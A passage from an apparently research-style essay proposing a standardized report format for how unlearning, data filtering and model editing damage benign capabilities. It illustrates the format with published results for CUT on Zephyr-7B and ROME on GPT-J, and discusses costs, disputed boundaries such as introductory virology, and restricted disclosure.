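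Evaluators of language models usually have the original model, so they can compare its answers to each question with those of the modified model. They can also generate more questions, as Rinberg and colleagues did, whereas a hospital that has seen 38 subtle fractures can't obtain another 300 on demand.

### The proposed format

The closest existing standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a checklist for reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) drew up its 28 criteria in consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. The criteria include the number of test questions, the uncertainty of the scores and the exact version of the model. None of the 28 covers benign abilities that a safeguard has damaged.

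The format below is a new proposal that combines methods from unlearning, medicine and statistics. No developer has tested it as a whole.

| Element | What the developer reports | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | What must go, what must stay and what is in dispute | The hazard levels of Li and colleagues |
| Planned strata | Scores for subjects on both sides of the boundary, chosen by experts | Schema completion, from Oakden-Rayner and colleagues |
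| Distance | Accuracy at several distances from the target | The ripple curves of Rinberg and colleagues |
| Worst strata | The largest loss in what must stay and the highest score left in what must go, with intervals | Oakden-Rayner and colleagues for losses, Wei and colleagues for what survives |
| Margins | The largest acceptable loss in each stratum, fixed beforehand | Non-inferiority tests, as in Singh's audit |
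| Search | Failures outside the plan, confirmed on fresh prompts | The search by Ko and colleagues and Kaplan's retest |
| Item-level results | The answer to each question before and after | The paired tests of Kübler and colleagues |
| Reference | The exact model used for comparison, original or retrained | Dolgova and Stich, and McCaslin and colleagues on versions |

Li and colleagues sketched three levels of knowledge for deciding what to remove. A model should keep general biology, such as what mitochondria do, but lose expert virology and reverse genetics. The third level, instructions for making a weapon, is the real hazard, and they hoped that a model without the expert knowledge would be unable to use those instructions.

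Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a finer division, used to decide which biology requests its model Claude Fable 5 may answer and which go to a weaker model. The four bands are clearly harmful, dual-use (useful for both good and harm), very likely benign but blocked as a safety margin, and clearly benign. These safeguards restrict access to knowledge without removing it, but the safety margin is a useful category for removal too. O'Brien and colleagues, for example, chose to filter out too much rather than too little. A developer who plans to sacrifice benign material should list it in advance, because otherwise any accidental loss could later be described as part of the safety margin.

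Developers should also set the margins for acceptable loss before testing. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state which results would have overturned their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions in advance. In a removal report, one condition might be that the method fails if accuracy on any protected subject falls by more than 5 points.

Item-level results are useful in privacy cases as well. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose a way for a provider to show users that it has acted on their deletion requests. For each record, the provider calculates

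G = average over the answer's tokens of (log probability before unlearning − log probability after)

A large G means the model has become much less likely to produce that answer. Tiwary and colleagues then reduce these scores to one AUC for separating deleted records from retained ones, and they regard methods below 0.95 as impossible to audit. But an AUC of 0.95 could mean that nine tenths of the deleted records are perfectly separated from the retained ones and the other tenth are indistinguishable from them, since 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. If the provider gave each user the score for their own record, the people in that tenth would learn that their records still look like retained ones.

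Few developers can afford to retrain a language model to use as the reference, but O'Brien and colleagues have released models trained with and without hazardous biology documents, and suggest using them to test unlearning. An evaluator can apply an unlearning method to a model trained with the documents and compare the result with a model trained without them.

The exact version matters because the same method can produce very different models. Li and colleagues' paper has two sets of results for SCRUB on Zephyr-7B, with an MT-Bench conversation score of 7.09 out of 10 in one table and 1.43 in another. The two sets probably come from different settings, but a reader can't tell which model the comparison with CUT refers to.

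### The format filled in for CUT on Zephyr-7B

The next table applies the format to CUT, using the results Li and colleagues published. "Empty" marks a result missing from their paper. Scores are percentages, and changes are in percentage points. The intervals treat the two runs as independent because answers to individual questions are unavailable.

| Stratum | Boundary | Questions | Before | After | Change | 95% interval |
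|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, all | Must go | 1,520 | 65.5 | 29.3 | −36.2 | −39.5 to −32.9 |
| Dual-use virology | Must go | 240 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Bioweapons, and reverse genetics (two categories) | Must go | 502 together | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens | Must go | 281 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Viral vector research | Must go | 345 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
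| Expanding access to pathogens | Must go | 152 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| WMDP computer security, all | Must go | 2,225 | 42.9 | 24.9 | −18.0 | −20.7 to −15.3 |
| Each of its eight categories | Must go | 21 to 410 | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| WMDP chemistry | Disputed | 412 | 44.2 | 40.5 | −3.7 | −10.4 to +3.0 |
| MMLU virology | Must stay | 166 | 52.4 | 22.9 | −29.5 | −39.4 to −19.6 |
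| MMLU computer security | Must stay | 100 | 63.0 | 50.0 | −13.0 | −26.6 to +0.6 |
| MMLU college biology | Must stay | 144 | 65.3 | 64.6 | −0.7 | −11.7 to +10.3 |
| MMLU college computer science | Must stay | 100 | 50.0 | 47.0 | −3.0 | −16.8 to +10.8 |
| Each of the other 53 MMLU subjects | Must stay | 100 to 1,534 | empty | empty | empty | empty |

Chemistry is in dispute because Li and colleagues used the chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge but did not try to remove it. They were unsure whether the benefit of removing it would outweigh the damage to general abilities.

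The remaining elements are mostly empty.

| Element | CUT on Zephyr-7B |
|---|---|
| Written boundary | Three levels with examples, but no ruling on each MMLU subject |
| Accuracy by distance | empty |
| Largest loss in what must stay | Virology, 29.5 points, the worst of the four subjects published |
| Highest score left in what must go | empty |
| Margins fixed beforehand | empty |
| Search for unplanned failures | empty |
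| Retest on fresh prompts | empty |
| Item-level results | empty |
| Comparison with the original model | Yes |
| Comparison with a retrained model | empty |

Li and colleagues could have filled all the empty cells in the larger table from answers they already had. A few of the scores would have been too noisy to use, because the reconnaissance category in computer security has only 21 questions. With that few, a score near 25% has a margin of error of about 19 points.

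The college biology score fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests the model kept this capability. But with 144 questions, the non-inferiority test can rule out only losses of 10 points or more. For college computer science, the limit is about 15 points.

Results from other models can't fill these gaps. Ko and colleagues searched for failures in Zephyr-7B, but after applying RMU, CUT's successor, to the model. Li and colleagues tried to recover the knowledge with an automated attack, but on Yi-34B and with one prompt from each domain. The attack had still not succeeded after 2,500 steps, although it succeeded within 50 on the original model. They tested relearning on a third model, Mistral-7B, where further training on computer-security text restored the WMDP score.

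### Removing one subject at a time

A completed form describes one model after one removal, but comparing methods in general requires results from many removals. In a forum discussion of his post *Deep Forgetting & Unlearning for Safely-Scoped LLMs* (scasper, 2023), the researcher Stephen Casper proposed taking n textbooks and n exams, removing the contents of each textbook from the model in turn, and testing the model on every exam. The results would form an n × n grid, and evaluators would make a separate grid for each technique that might recover the lost knowledge.

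Another user, Gabe M, proposed using MMLU's 57 subjects as both the rows and the columns. Scores on the diagonal, where the removed subject is also the one tested, should fall to 25%, and all the others should stay where they were. Gabe M also suggested a formula. If x is accuracy on the removed subject, and a and b are the accuracies on another subject before and after, then

forgetting = the smaller of (1 − x)/0.75 and x/0.25

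retention = the smaller of (1 − b)/(1 − a) and (b − 0.25)/(a − 0.25)

Forgetting and retention both equal 1 when removal is perfect. Forgetting drops as accuracy moves above or below 25%, the chance level, because a model that is wrong more often than chance must still contain some information about the right answers. The score for one removal is forgetting multiplied by the average retention over all the other subjects, and the method's final score is the mean over all removals.

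Li and colleagues' removals of physics, economics and law from Zephyr-7B make up a small part of such a grid. Gabe M's formulas give the following values.

| Removed | Forgetting | Related subject | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 0.89 | Mathematics | 0.89 |
| Economics | 0.95 | Econometrics | 0.57 |
| Law | 0.92 | Jurisprudence | 0.16 |

CUT removed all three about equally well, but the damage to related subjects ranged from slight to nearly total. The combined score would hide this difference, so the grid is more useful than a single number. If removing law harmed only jurisprudence, the average retention over 56 subjects would still be 0.985.

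A full grid would take 57 removals and have 3,192 cells off the diagonal. Chance alone would make about 160 of those cells look damaged at the 5% level, so the evaluator would have to correct for multiple tests. Running 57 removals is feasible for unlearning on a small model, where each is a short training run, but data filtering would require training 57 models from scratch. The grid also tests precision only between subjects. As Gabe M pointed out, the dangerous material is usually a small part of a subject, so a method could do well on the grid and still fail to separate hazardous virology from ordinary virology.

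Gabe M also suggested rejecting any method that changes an unrelated benchmark by more than a small amount, such as 0.1%. This fixes the margin beforehand, but the margin is too small to check. If 0.1% means 0.1 percentage points, a non-inferiority test at Singh's median disagreement rate would need about 866,000 questions per benchmark, roughly 60 times as many as MMLU has.

### A shorter version for factual edits

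The report for a batch of edits can be shorter, because each edit already specifies the answer that must change. The developer mainly has to check related facts. The table lists the checks and gives the results for ROME on GPT-J from the studies by Yao, Hoelscher-Obermaier, Yang and their colleagues described earlier. "None" means that none of the three studies reports that result for ROME on GPT-J.

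| Check | ROME on GPT-J |
|---|---|
| New fact, in free answers of natural length | none |
| Other facts about the edited subject | 78.9% |
| Facts that follow from the edit | 50.9% |
| Unrelated prompts on their own | 79%, against 83% unedited |
| Unrelated prompts after a mention of the edit | 33%, against 63% unedited |
| Single edits that wreck the model | 85 on CounterFact |
| Results by group, for edits about people | none |
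| Results after the whole batch, in several orders | none |
| Margins fixed beforehand | none |

The three studies used different edits and scored them differently, so the column does not describe any one batch. A developer with a real batch can run every check on it. Asking ten questions about each subject would mean 1,000 questions for 100 edits, and the developer should cluster them by subject when calculating the interval. The report should also name the edits that did the most damage. If a batch is too large to check in full, a random sample of subjects is enough to estimate the averages, but the developer should check every edit whose subject is a single common word, because ROME's collapses occurred on such subjects.

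### Cost, and training to the test

Writing the questions would be the main expense. WMDP cost more than $200,000 to develop, or at least $48 a question. At that price, ten strata with 750 questions each, the number needed for a 5-point margin, would cost at least $360,000. Generated questions, such as those of Rinberg and colleagues, are much cheaper, because experts only have to choose the strata and check a sample. A developer that can't afford even that can still publish subject scores and item-level results from tests it has already run.

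Once the strata are public, developers may train their models to do well on them. When Ko and colleagues tried to repair the damage, protecting one set of prompts seemed to move it elsewhere. A developer who protects the published strata could likewise pass every planned test while damaging abilities the strata don't cover.

Keeping some test questions secret helps. While building WMDP, Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions that experts considered too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on this private set was close to accuracy on the public one, both before and after CUT, so CUT had not merely suppressed the published questions. But the same project produced both sets, and a private set can't reveal damage to a subject it doesn't cover. Evaluators should therefore run a new search on the final model, after the developer has stopped adjusting it.

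### Whether introductory virology should go

Li and colleagues wanted the model to keep introductory virology, so for them its 22.9% accuracy after CUT is collateral loss and the method's worst failure. Someone who thinks a general-purpose model doesn't need virology would call the same result a complete success, because the knowledge was thoroughly removed.

There are serious arguments for the stricter view. In his 2023 post, scasper argues that language models should know only what they need to. A commenter named aog adds that a model might assemble dangerous knowledge from individually harmless textbooks. Rinberg and colleagues cite a similar observation by Barez and colleagues, that models can rebuild a removed capability from benign fragments, so a clean removal would have to remove the fragments too. If that is right, any method that removes the hazard will also cause some loss in virology.

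The same knowledge often serves both harmful and beneficial purposes. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed from toxic components of snake venom. Growing a pathogen can be a step toward a weapon or a live vaccine. Li and colleagues think the balance differs between fields. Knowledge of past bioweapons programmes is of little use for defence, so a developer can remove it without losing much of value. But most knowledge of computer security helps defenders as much as attackers.

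Their compromise is structured access, in which most people use the unlearned model and approved researchers use the original. Anthropic has moved partly towards this. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, and an August 2026 update cut blocked requests by about 85%. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model while Anthropic develops a programme for verified scientists. Structured access reduces the effect of a loss in virology on professionals, but the loss still affects students and nurses without approval.

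A reporting format can keep developers from settling this disagreement without telling readers, though it can't resolve the disagreement itself. Developers can list introductory virology as disputed and publish its score without calling it a success or a failure. Readers can then decide for themselves whether that knowledge should have been removed.

### What a detailed map gives away

A table of surviving capabilities could help attackers. If a developer reported that a model had lost its capabilities in five of WMDP's six biology categories but kept them in the sixth, an attacker would know which category to try first. Item-level results would help even more.

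McCaslin and colleagues propose that developers reporting dangerous-capability tests leave sensitive details out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government AI security institute, and publish that body's statement about what it saw. The same approach works for removal reports. The restricted part would contain the category scores and individual answers for the material that must be removed. The public part could give the highest score remaining after removal without naming the category. Results for what must stay are much less risky to publish, and users need them to know what the model has lost.

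A drawback of restriction is that readers must trust the independent body. If the model's weights are public, the developer also gains almost nothing by withholding scores on public questions such as WMDP's, because anyone can run those questions and get the scores themselves. The developer may still have reason to keep private questions private.

### What developers have published

Recent documents from the large developers give little information about how their data filters affect useful capabilities. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that OpenAI filtered the two open models' training data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) filters it had built for GPT-4o. A companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), adds that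 OpenAI roughly halved the amount of data from several biology-related datasets. This could easily weaken performance on ordinary biology, but neither passage gives biology scores from before and after the cut.

Descriptions from 2026 are vaguer. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, mentions "deduplication and classification" in its account of filtering but names no subject that was filtered. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* describes the text as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". Test results would be out of place in a summary of training data, but this one also doesn't name the subjects that the safety filter targeted.

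In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, says that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright risks. In a blog post about their study, O'Brien and colleagues write that some developers report safety filtering but none describe their methods. Outsiders can still compare a report with a checklist that its developer never used. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applied the STREAM checklist to three model reports from spring 2025.

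The closest thing to results by domain is in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, a research post by Anthropic staff (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The team trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, which gave them the reference that unlearning studies usually lack. Filtering lowered WMDP accuracy from 33.7% to 30.8%, removing a third of the model's above-chance score. They reported separate results for prose, code, mathematics, MMLU as a whole, and MMLU's chemistry and biology questions. They singled out chemistry and biology because an overly aggressive filter would harm those subjects first, and their tests confirmed that the main trade-off was there.

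This covers two elements of the format well, the reference model and a planned stratum near the target. The stratum is still broad, since virology has no score of its own. Chen and colleagues tested their classifiers on documents a language model wrote in answer to WMDP and MMLU science questions, and later judged the trained models on questions from the same sources. The filter may therefore look more precise on these benchmarks than it would on other text. They also chose one filtering threshold from a range of results and reported "no significant drop" at that threshold, without fixing a margin beforehand.
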